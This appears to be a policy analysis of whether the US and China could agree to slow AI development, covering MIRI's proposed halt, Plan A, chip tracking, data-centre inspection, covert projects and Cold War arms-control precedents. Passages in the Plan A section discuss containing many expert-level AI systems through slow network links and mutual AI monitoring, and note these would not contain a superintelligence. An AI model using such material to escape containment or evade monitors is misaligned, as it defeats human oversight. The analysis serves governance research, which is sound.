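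A state that stays out of the race can also reduce risk by doing safety research. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a case in which a rival puts all its effort into capabilities but gets half the value of anyone else's safety research. In one version, a state does best by putting all its effort into safety and giving up its chance of winning, even though the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The model is rough, and the result depends on the rival using the research.

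### What could change the calculation

No one knows the value of C for China or the United States, and governments act on their own estimates. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing. They cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, and the government safety institutes that followed. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since called the danger a hoax. The American public is more worried than he is. In February 2026, 63 percent told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 percent said too slowly. That worry may affect elections without raising a president's estimate of C from 1 to 4.

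The government that fears catastrophe less can decide the outcome for both. Suppose Washington puts C at 1 and Beijing puts it at 4. Washington then races regardless of what Beijing does. If a second racer adds no risk, Beijing races too, even though it would prefer joint restraint. If a second racer doubles the risk, Beijing stays out and the United States races alone. Expert warnings that persuade only one government may therefore fail to produce an agreement, and might only make that government easier to beat.

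Tan doubts that even a serious accident would slow the race. An accident would mainly make leaders think a catastrophe would be worse, and that harm cancels out when a government compares winning the race with losing it. If the government believed its own AI was safer than its rival's, an accident might even make it speed up.

But an accident may also change how likely leaders think a catastrophe is, which matters in both kinds of model. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 100, cutting the chance that AGI is safe from 80 to 40 percent reduces the advantage of going first from 7 to 3. In the table's example, if the risk from a single racer doubles to 30 percent, joint restraint becomes stable at a C of about 0.7 instead of 2.3. An accident could therefore make an agreement much more likely between states that still think restraint is possible, but it could do much less to keep two states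 from racing if they are sure of each other's bad intentions.

Leaders' beliefs about their rivals may be easier to change than their beliefs about AI. Rendall and colleagues suspect that Beijing is not committed to a race to ASI. If they are right, American officials who treat it as certain that China will race are ignoring the case in which holding back would serve US interests. AI Impacts adds that if the United States wanted to slow down and only fear of China prevented it, China could propose a joint slowdown. Washington could test China's intentions by proposing one itself.

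Tan also calculates what share of the winner's gains the loser would have to receive for neither state to deploy too early. With the numbers used above, it would be about 49 percent. The winner would be strongly tempted to keep everything, so a promise to share would need some guarantee.

### Why the states would still need to check

An agreement can be stable in a model because each state knows what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of their game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. They conclude that China and the United States can cooperate only if they have ways to verify each other's commitments.

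In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. A country that cheats may lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds, but this prospect deters cheating only if its rival can detect it and later rounds are likely. When careful development brings greater benefits in the rounds before AGI, raising the chance that AGI arrives in a given round from 5 to 50 percent makes the temptation to cheat weigh 19 times as heavily against those benefits. An agreement made while AGI still seems some way off should therefore be easier to keep than one made at the last moment.

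Seeing a rival's progress could be dangerous near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a leader whose rival is far behind. But a follower that sees the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe system in self-defense. Limits that keep both states well short of that point would make this less likely.

A pause can also become harder to keep over time, even if neither government changes its mind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause while their computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a country has, the faster it could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. Deterring such a breakout takes more and more monitoring, and the cost of that monitoring eventually exceeds what one of the countries gains from the pause.

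In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After a two-year pause, it would need less than six months. Restraint stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to begin one. These figures depend on invented values for what each country gains, but they suggest that two governments that sincerely want a moratorium could still fail to sustain it if they let their chip stocks grow unchecked.

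## Proposed agreements, how compliance would be checked and how they could fail

An agreement to pause must specify what happens to the chips that both countries would otherwise keep accumulating. The two most detailed proposals differ greatly on this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban large training runs and much AI research, possibly for decades. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, both countries would build huge data centers and keep developing AI, but slowly and in public, and each could destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down.

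### MIRI's halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (the arithmetic operations that chips perform). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models that already existed.

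Under the proposed agreement, no one could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary computer owners. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones.

The draft also restricts research. It calls this "normally a bad idea" but treats it as necessary, because better algorithms would let people build stronger AI without exceeding the limits on compute. The ban would cover work that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, and would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would be evidence of forbidden research.

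The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country was working toward superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. The draft keeps the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, but ties it to rules known in advance.

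Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, cost industry a lot of money and perhaps expose secrets. In November 2025 they thought it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately. But it mainly controls training, and they warn that once AI can do much of the work of building AI, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. AI already does some of that work, so a government that adopted the agreement now would probably need these more intrusive controls too.

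### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, China and the United States make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over all AI research. They tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, trace the chips already sold, and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls these data centers "whitesites".

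Companies keep training new models there under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI about as good as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, though the pause can continue if alignment is still unsolved by then.

Companies would also have to publish their research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes a website with live logs of what every research data center is doing, though customers' conversations would stay private. He prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could misbehave between visits or pass off dangerous work as harmless. Rival companies would understand the logs and have a strong incentive to complain about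 what they saw in them. Openness would also let other companies catch up, so no single company would control the best AI.

The last part of Plan A is "mutually assured compute destruction", which aims to make both sides lose the chips they have added since signing the deal if it collapses. Chips in new American data centers would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. As a cruder safeguard, Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might build its new data centers in a country such as Mongolia and China might build its own in one such as Canada, where each side could seize the other's data centers without attacking its rival's homeland.

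One reader of *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* objected that the cap on capabilities is far too high, because a million AI systems as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would be uncontrollable under any regulations. Plan A would confine the systems to data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. Astral Codex Ten concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. It is unclear whether they would contain a million AI systems with the skills of expert hackers, but Plan A depends on them doing so for years.

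Kokotajlo thinks the plan's greatest danger is that regulators could mistakenly approve something unsafe, even if nobody cheats. For example, a company could propose a method that lets AI learn continuously on the job, and its regulator could approve it before discovering that it breaks the alignment techniques everyone had been using. This danger is much smaller under MIRI's halt, because regulators would not be approving increasingly powerful systems.

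Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One tentative idea is to require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and training. Kokotajlo guesses this would slow AI progress by 25 to 50 percent, and that China would gain only a little because it copies so much American work.

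### A joint laboratory

The United States and China could build the most advanced AI together in one laboratory instead of policing each other's companies. Neither would have to fear losing a race to the other, and their scientists, working side by side, would see far more of the work than an inspector would.

A joint laboratory would not remove the need for inspections. Each government could still run a secret project at home, using the best ideas its scientists brought back from the laboratory. If the partnership broke up, both governments might leave with a copy of the world's most advanced model and start a race from a worse position than before. The laboratory's staff would also know no more than anyone else about how to align a superintelligence. This is partly why Scher and colleagues reject a joint project as a substitute for a halt, although they suggest that a globally monitored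 project might be one of the conditions for ending the halt later.

Plan A gets some of the same benefits by publishing research while leaving the companies separate, so that no small group could easily seize the most powerful AI.

### Counting the chips

All three designs depend on knowing where advanced AI chips are. This is fairly feasible because only a few companies design them, only a few factories make them, and most end up in very large data centers. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips from sales records, power use and other traces.

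The record of export controls is less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025) describes smugglers labeling shipments as tea or toys. Inspections don't always help. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress reports that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

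An agreement would change some of this, because China would be helping to count chips that it now has strong reasons to ignore. But China would have to declare hundreds of thousands of chips that entered the country illegally, and it might refuse unless the United States promised not to punish the buyers. Epoch's range is also so wide that if China declared 660,000 smuggled chips, American officials could not tell whether that was all of them or less than half.

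New chips are easier to track than old ones because auditors can record each chip at the factory and follow it to its data center. That would require a permanent system of inspectors and records covering American, Chinese and Taiwanese factories, and nothing like it exists. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but tracking only the new ones would not be enough, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total.

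### Inspecting data centers

Once a government has declared a data center, inspectors can check that the chips are there and stay there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately with very simple methods: visiting the building, counting the chips and installing security cameras. The main obstacle is getting permission to enter.

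Chips might eventually report their own location, so inspectors would need to make fewer visits. Some useful features are already on the market. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes "attestation", by which a chip proves to an outsider that it is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates. A related feature can prove which program is running in a protected part of the chip. But companies developed these tools to protect customers from hackers, and a government that owns the building and wants to cheat would be much better able to defeat them than hackers are. China might also suspect that an American-designed chip reports whatever the American government wants it to report. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access until engineers can make chips that resist tampering.

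Counting chips and locating them does not reveal whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

### Checking what the chips are doing

To tell these apart, inspectors can use a network tap to watch the data that moves between chips. The tap copies this traffic without interrupting it. But the traffic contains customers' data and the company's secrets, so the operator will not simply hand it over.

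*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way around this. As the data center works, the inspector receives only a "hash" of each piece of traffic, a short code computed from it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the data, but it will no longer match if the operator later changes the data. The operator stores the originals. From time to time the inspector picks some at random, and the operator has to put them into a sealed computer that neither side controls alone. That computer repeats the calculation and releases only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the work was training or ordinary use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same design and says it could also check that a data center runs only approved models.

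Random checks can catch large violations with little effort. If 1 percent of the recorded work breaks the rules, the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent after about 300 checks. If the share is 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000. A big training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, so it would be hard to hide among the honest work. The calculation assumes that the taps recorded everything and that the operator hasn't tampered with them, so a cheating government would try to bypass the taps or tamper with them.

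Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the traffic inside a data center would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent to the cost of building it. Ordinary hardware can already do most of what is needed, but there is too much traffic to record it all, and engineers still have to work out how to secure the taps and fit them into existing systems. Sensors that measure power use could provide a separate check because they do not depend on the network.

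*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's current pilot of verification technology on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A large data center has thousands of racks. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government sponsor test sites and help build one fully verifiable data center. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one or two years to get ready. That may be long enough to get the devices ready, but each government would then need time to convince itself that the other could not fool them.

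*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study, is fairly optimistic about checking compliance at large data centers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the study is much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. A slowdown might therefore fail to limit military AI. Inspectors might confirm that China had not trained a new model above the limit and still learn nothing about what its drones can do.

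### Looking for what nobody declared

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about, so governments have to find hidden ones themselves. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls the methods for doing this national technical means. They need no permission from the other side. Satellites can spot large buildings and cooling equipment, and spies can look for unexplained power use or chip purchases. Half a million H100 chips, drawing about 700 watts each, would use about 350 megawatts before cooling, as much as a medium-sized power station produces.

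American intelligence agencies already have satellites and spies, but the Institute for Progress thinks they still need to develop ways to monitor compute. Analysts can't identify a data center by its power use alone, because aluminum smelters and many other industrial sites also use hundreds of megawatts.

Researchers would be difficult to hide because so few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world could contribute to frontier research. If 50 of the best Chinese researchers stopped publishing and moved to a remote province, someone would probably notice. Under the draft agreement, officials would interview researchers regularly and protect those who report violations. Only these interviews and reports can detect forbidden research done on a whiteboard or a handful of chips.

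Whistleblowing would work less well in China than in the United States. An American engineer who discovers a secret project can go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by reporting one. Offers of asylum might help a little. The United States would have to rely more on satellites and spies, while China could learn a good deal from American leaks.

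### How far a covert project could get

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a scenario in which the Chinese government hides a project under a hydroelectric dam. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Epoch's median estimate is that China had already smuggled in more than 500,000 by the end of 2025, so the amount hidden in the scenario is not implausibly large.

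A hidden project would be slow because it would lack compute. The team estimates that it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. They also estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relationship holds when compute is reduced, speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.7, and a project with a thirtieth of the compute would be about 11 times slower. Work that would have taken a leading company one year would take the project about 11, which is consistent with the team's conclusion that a hidden project would need more than a decade.

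The team estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would match the best human experts before 2040 without being detected. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that the team's members had different intuitions and remain very unsure.

Critics of Plan A point out that a hidden project could use the discoveries every company would be publishing. For this reason, Plan A calls for progress to come mainly from bigger data centers and only to a small extent from better algorithms, since a hidden project can copy only the algorithms. The plan also lets the open projects speed up if someone suspects a secret competitor. But speeding up gives the competitor more to copy and uses up time that the agreement was supposed to reserve for alignment.

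Kokotajlo has a more general reply to people who think a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years. If it could, he argues, today's giant data centers could do so in a few months, and those people should be even more alarmed about the present race. This is right if compute matters as much as the team believes. But if progress depends mostly on good ideas, a small project might be only two or three times slower than a large one, so it could be a serious threat even if the large ones were not about to reach superintelligence.

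### How cheaper training wears down a limit

A fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive every year as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Occasionally a single invention produces a much larger drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

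An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them, the limit MIRI proposes, do about 5 × 10²³ in a year. That is half of what the agreement allows in a single training run. The table shows how much compute the same result would have taken at the start of the agreement. The last column assumes that the restrictions on research slow the improvement from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, which is only a guess.

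| Years after signing | If algorithms improve 3 times a year | If they improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10²⁸ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could secretly train a model equivalent to DeepSeek's R1 after about two years. At the slower rate, this would become possible after about five years. After a decade, the accumulated gains would differ by a factor of 1,000, which is the main argument for restricting research even though doing so would limit scientific freedom.

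The Executive Council could lower the limits as algorithms improved, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues say governments might eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. So a halt that relied on compute limits alone would probably last years, not decades. Even with the research ban, one unlucky discovery could shorten the halt.

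Plan A has the same weakness. It projects finishing by about 2040, partly to make use of the agreement while it still works. A regulator can forbid companies to use a dangerous algorithm, but the algorithm will be public, so a hidden project can use it anyway.

### If the deal collapses

Plan A estimates about an even chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that a collapse could leave the world worse off than having no deal at all. During the slowdown, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By Plan A's own rule, an intelligence explosion that would have lasted a year before this growth would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

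The rule about compute therefore has both advantages and disadvantages. The table shows how it applies to a hidden project and to a collapse, and includes two cases in which compute matters less.

| Effect of ten times the compute | Time a hidden project needs for one year's work | Speed-up after a collapse in 2033 | Speed-up after a collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster | 11 years | 25 times | 625 times |
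| 3 times faster | 5 years | 9 times | 81 times |
| 2 times faster | 3 years | 4 times | 16 times |

Plan A can't assume that secret cheating and a collapse of the agreement are both minor risks, because both depend on how much compute matters to AI progress. If it matters a great deal, a secret project would be slow, but a collapse would be very dangerous. If it matters less, a collapse would be milder, but a secret project may finish before the agreement has served its purpose.

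These proposals rely on destroying compute to prevent the worst outcomes if an agreement collapses, but Davidson doubts that this would happen in time. If an intelligence explosion takes days, the other side has to detect the violation and act within hours. Meanwhile, the cheating government could copy its new model to a safe place or send troops to guard its data centers. It might also have disabled the kill switches.

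Davidson is most worried that nobody would choose to use them. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking, and here it might keep a country from punishing a violation, because China would lose its own data centers if it destroyed America's. By the late 2030s robots could quickly rebuild data centers, so China would have to destroy factories too, and by then that could mean the loss of most of the economy on both sides.

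Let D be the harm to a country from losing its compute and factories, L the harm from a catastrophe, and q how much the destruction would reduce the chance of that catastrophe. Pressing the button is worthwhile only if q is greater than D/L. If losing most of the economy is a twentieth as bad as extinction, a government should press the button when doing so lowers the chance of extinction by more than 5 percentage points. D rises as the economy comes to depend more on AI, so a country that cheats can take larger risks before another government has reason to press the button.

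Kokotajlo accepts this and even thinks the cost should be high, so that governments do not destroy each other's chips over a tariff. If China believed an American project was probably safe, it might let the project go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present race because everyone would have had years to study the evidence. That argument is reasonable if a country breaks the deal openly and has a good safety case, but less convincing if it breaks the deal suddenly and leaves its rivals a day to decide.

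The two countries' incentives are also uneven. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each side stores older chips that the other can't destroy, and the United States has ten times as many. If both lost their new data centers, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, and American leaders would know this.

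Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck the world economy with no human able to prevent it. The Soviet "dead hand" system posed a similar risk with nuclear weapons.

Davidson also suggests a simpler agreement, in which the two countries would stop building data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement collapsed, they would have to build new data centers before they could go much faster. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but worries that no one can undo the discovery of an algorithm, and that AI that improves through new designs may be harder to understand than AI that is simply larger. Plenty of compute would also let a company use a safe method that was ten times less efficient.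 Davidson answers that governments could start with few chips and add more later if needed, but would find it very hard to give up trillions of dollars' worth once they had them. Davidson's argument seems the better one for the early years, when nobody would know how well verification worked.

A similar objection applies to the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which also leaves existing chips in place. A country that left the agreement could begin a large training run almost at once. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose not to propose this because they thought governments would be less likely to accept it.

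Seeking an agreement can be safer than racing despite the even odds of collapse. With the same illustrative risks as before, 20 percent for racing and 5 percent for an agreement that holds, it is safer as long as the risk after a collapse is below 35 percent. That risk depends largely on how many new chips there are and how much alignment research people have done in the meantime.

### Whom an agreement would bind and what it would reveal

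The usual American objection to an agreement to pause dangerous AI development is that the United States might comply while China did not. Vice President JD Vance raised this objection when an interviewer asked him about a pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) quotes his fear that if China did not pause too, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Chinese officials have at least as much reason as American officials to worry about the other side cheating. Before the deal in Plan A, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's compute and China has 8 percent. If each secretly kept 1.5 percent of its own chips, the American project would be ten times as large as the Chinese one. But American journalists and employees would be more likely than their Chinese counterparts to expose a secret project. Each government could plausibly think that the other was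 better able to cheat.

Even if both countries complied, Plan A could change the balance of power between them. China would nearly catch up in compute and get all American research for free. If the destruction of compute failed and a race began, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Davidson, who considers a Chinese victory likely to end in rule by a single dictator, still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of such a dictatorship. He would like a version that preserved more of the American lead, but it's hard to see why China would sign it.

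The main difficulty with bargaining is agreeing on which country, if either, stays ahead. Two commentators whose objections appear in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it in second place, and one of them also expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. If both predictions are right, the two countries could not reach an agreement, however good the inspections were. The post replies that many agreements looked impossible for the same reason until governments signed them.

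Inspections could also reveal things a government wants to keep secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as proving that a country obeys the rules while its most important secrets stay safe. Hashes and sealed computers are meant to keep models and customers' data secret during these checks. They can't hide the location of the chips, which the other side has to know, and a country considering a preventive attack could use a list of every large data center to choose targets. Publishing all research would reveal algorithms to everyone, including terrorists and countries that have not joined.

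MIRI and the AI Futures Project agree that governments can begin before settling all of this. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, then adding limits as trust and political support grow. Kokotajlo wants the United States to pay for verification devices now. Better devices would be useful under almost any agreement, and testing them doesn't commit either country to slowing down. If the two governments wait until an intelligence explosion is obviously near, they may urgently want a deal but have no way to verify compliance.

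## What rival states have agreed before, and what Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Rival governments have tried before to control each other's most dangerous weapons. During the Cold War, a plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, the Soviet Union secretly broke a treaty on biological weapons, and a series of missile agreements mostly worked. China and the United States have agreed to much less on AI than those missile agreements required. In 2026 they set up official talks and promised a channel for reporting accidents, but neither accepted any limit on what it may build.

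### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

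Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones before discussing inspections. Neither side would go first, and the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Stalin might have refused any terms, because his scientists were already building a bomb with the help of spies. But the terms were also hard for a weaker country to accept. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its project and open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified time. Amodei's idea of negotiating while American export controls stay in place would put China in a similar position.

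The episode also counts against Aschenbrenner's hope that a rival will accept a deal once it sees that it is losing. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union chose to catch up. But the Soviets needed only three more years, and China might choose differently if it thought it had no time to catch up.

A halt to superintelligence development would avoid one of the Baruch Plan's problems. Nobody has built ASI, so neither country would have to destroy a weapon it already had, and both could stop on the same day. But the United States would still be ahead, and China might object to that as much as the Soviet Union objected to the American atomic monopoly.

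### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Richard Nixon had already ended the American program in 1969, so the treaty required the United States to give up little.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that also made vaccines and so had an innocent reason to own the equipment. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,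 defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so in 1987 its members began exchanging yearly declarations about their laboratories to try to make up for that. The Soviet declarations left out the country's weapons program. Voluntary disclosure works only if governments are honest, and the steps that China and the United States took in 2026 have the same weakness.

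AI research resembles biology in that a small team can make an important discovery in an ordinary building, and the same work can serve a harmless product or a forbidden one. Training a frontier model is easier to detect than such research because it takes many chips and a lot of electricity. A ban on superintelligence that relied on promises alone would repeat the mistake of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It might fail even faster, because AI makes money and has many military uses, whereas most governments doubted that germs were useful weapons.

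The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program after the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed its own citizens. That gives some reason to doubt that the fear of losing control will keep governments honest about AI, as some people expect.

### The missile treaties

The Soviet Union and the United States signed their first agreement limiting long-range missiles in 1972. It froze the number of launchers because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054.

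The United States accepted the lower number because it led in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. Rivals can therefore agree to unequal limits if each is ahead in something. This partly answers critics who expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it second in AI, although Washington would still have to offer something Beijing wanted enough to agree.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 SALT I agreement did not limit warheads, and the United States and the Soviet Union then added thousands of them without building more launchers. A limit on chips has the same gap, because better algorithms let the same chips do more.

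Later treaties relied on inspectors as well as satellites. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, 2,692 in total. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Counting new AI chips as they leave the factory would be a similar job.

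The United States and the Soviet Union took 15 years to move from satellite monitoring to inspectors at the factory gate, probably longer than governments have before superintelligence. But most of that delay was political. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, so two governments that want inspections can agree on them within three years.

Small violations of missile treaties also mattered less. If one side hid 20 missiles, the other could still destroy its cities, so the cheater gained very little. A country that secretly built ASI might gain a decisive advantage over its rival. Limits on AI would therefore need stricter checks, or would have to stop both countries far enough from superintelligence that a small violation would not matter.

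Governments are now moving away from such treaties. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, which capped Russia's and the United States' deployed long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). Washington wants China to join a replacement, but Beijing refuses to negotiate reductions because its arsenal is much smaller (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China is also behind in AI and could use the same argument to delay talks on limits until it catches up.

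### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely a story told by Americans. He saw little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing superintelligence, and warned that Americans could bring the race about by talking as if China's leaders were pursuing it.

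Chinese policy gives him some support. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI adoption by people and businesses, including 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but set no date for superintelligence. A state that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals can do well with models a few months behind the best, so it has less reason to rush.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to artificial superintelligence whose last stage was AI that improves itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. Alibaba sells computing, so it profits from grand predictions, but so do American companies that people readily describe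 as racing.

The Chinese state's plans and spending are harder to interpret. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to the security magazine War on the Rocks (2026). That phrase suggests a race, but it could equally describe batteries or spacecraft. Bank of America estimated that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI in 2025, more than half of it from the government. The largest American technology companies planned to invest more than $300 billion that year. The gap is weak evidence that China is not racing, because export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy. Much of the state's money goes to making chips at home, which Beijing would want whether or not its leaders believed in superintelligence.

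Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay shows how a Chinese government that feared AI might still reject an American plan to slow its development. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while asking for restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. His complaint is accurate, but it is aimed more at the restrictions than at pacing, so it is little evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer that treated both countries alike.

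In a remark that fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, Liu Shaoshan, who leads robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization. A government is likely to protect and push such a company harder than an ordinary one.

In a 2021 position paper on military uses of AI, the Chinese government warned that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, War on the Rocks reports. The magazine adds that China thinks about AI's risks to Communist Party rule, which would give the government a selfish reason to keep AI under control. But a paper about military uses is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think about superintelligence.

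Several Chinese companies are probably trying to build superintelligence. The state probably wants to be strong in AI and independent of American suppliers, but it has not publicly ordered a sprint to superintelligence. A secret sprint is possible, but a large one would need chips that Chinese companies already lack. Chinese commentators also expect pressure to speed China up. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among them that further American restrictions will push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency.

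### From Geneva to the September summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. China's State Council called the discussion "in-depth, professional and constructive", and the White House called it "candid and constructive", as SecurityWeek reported. The talks produced no agreement, and no second session followed under Biden.

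In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the statement. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to change anything. The statement covers only the final decision, so either country could still use AI to analyze radar data and warn its president of incoming missiles.

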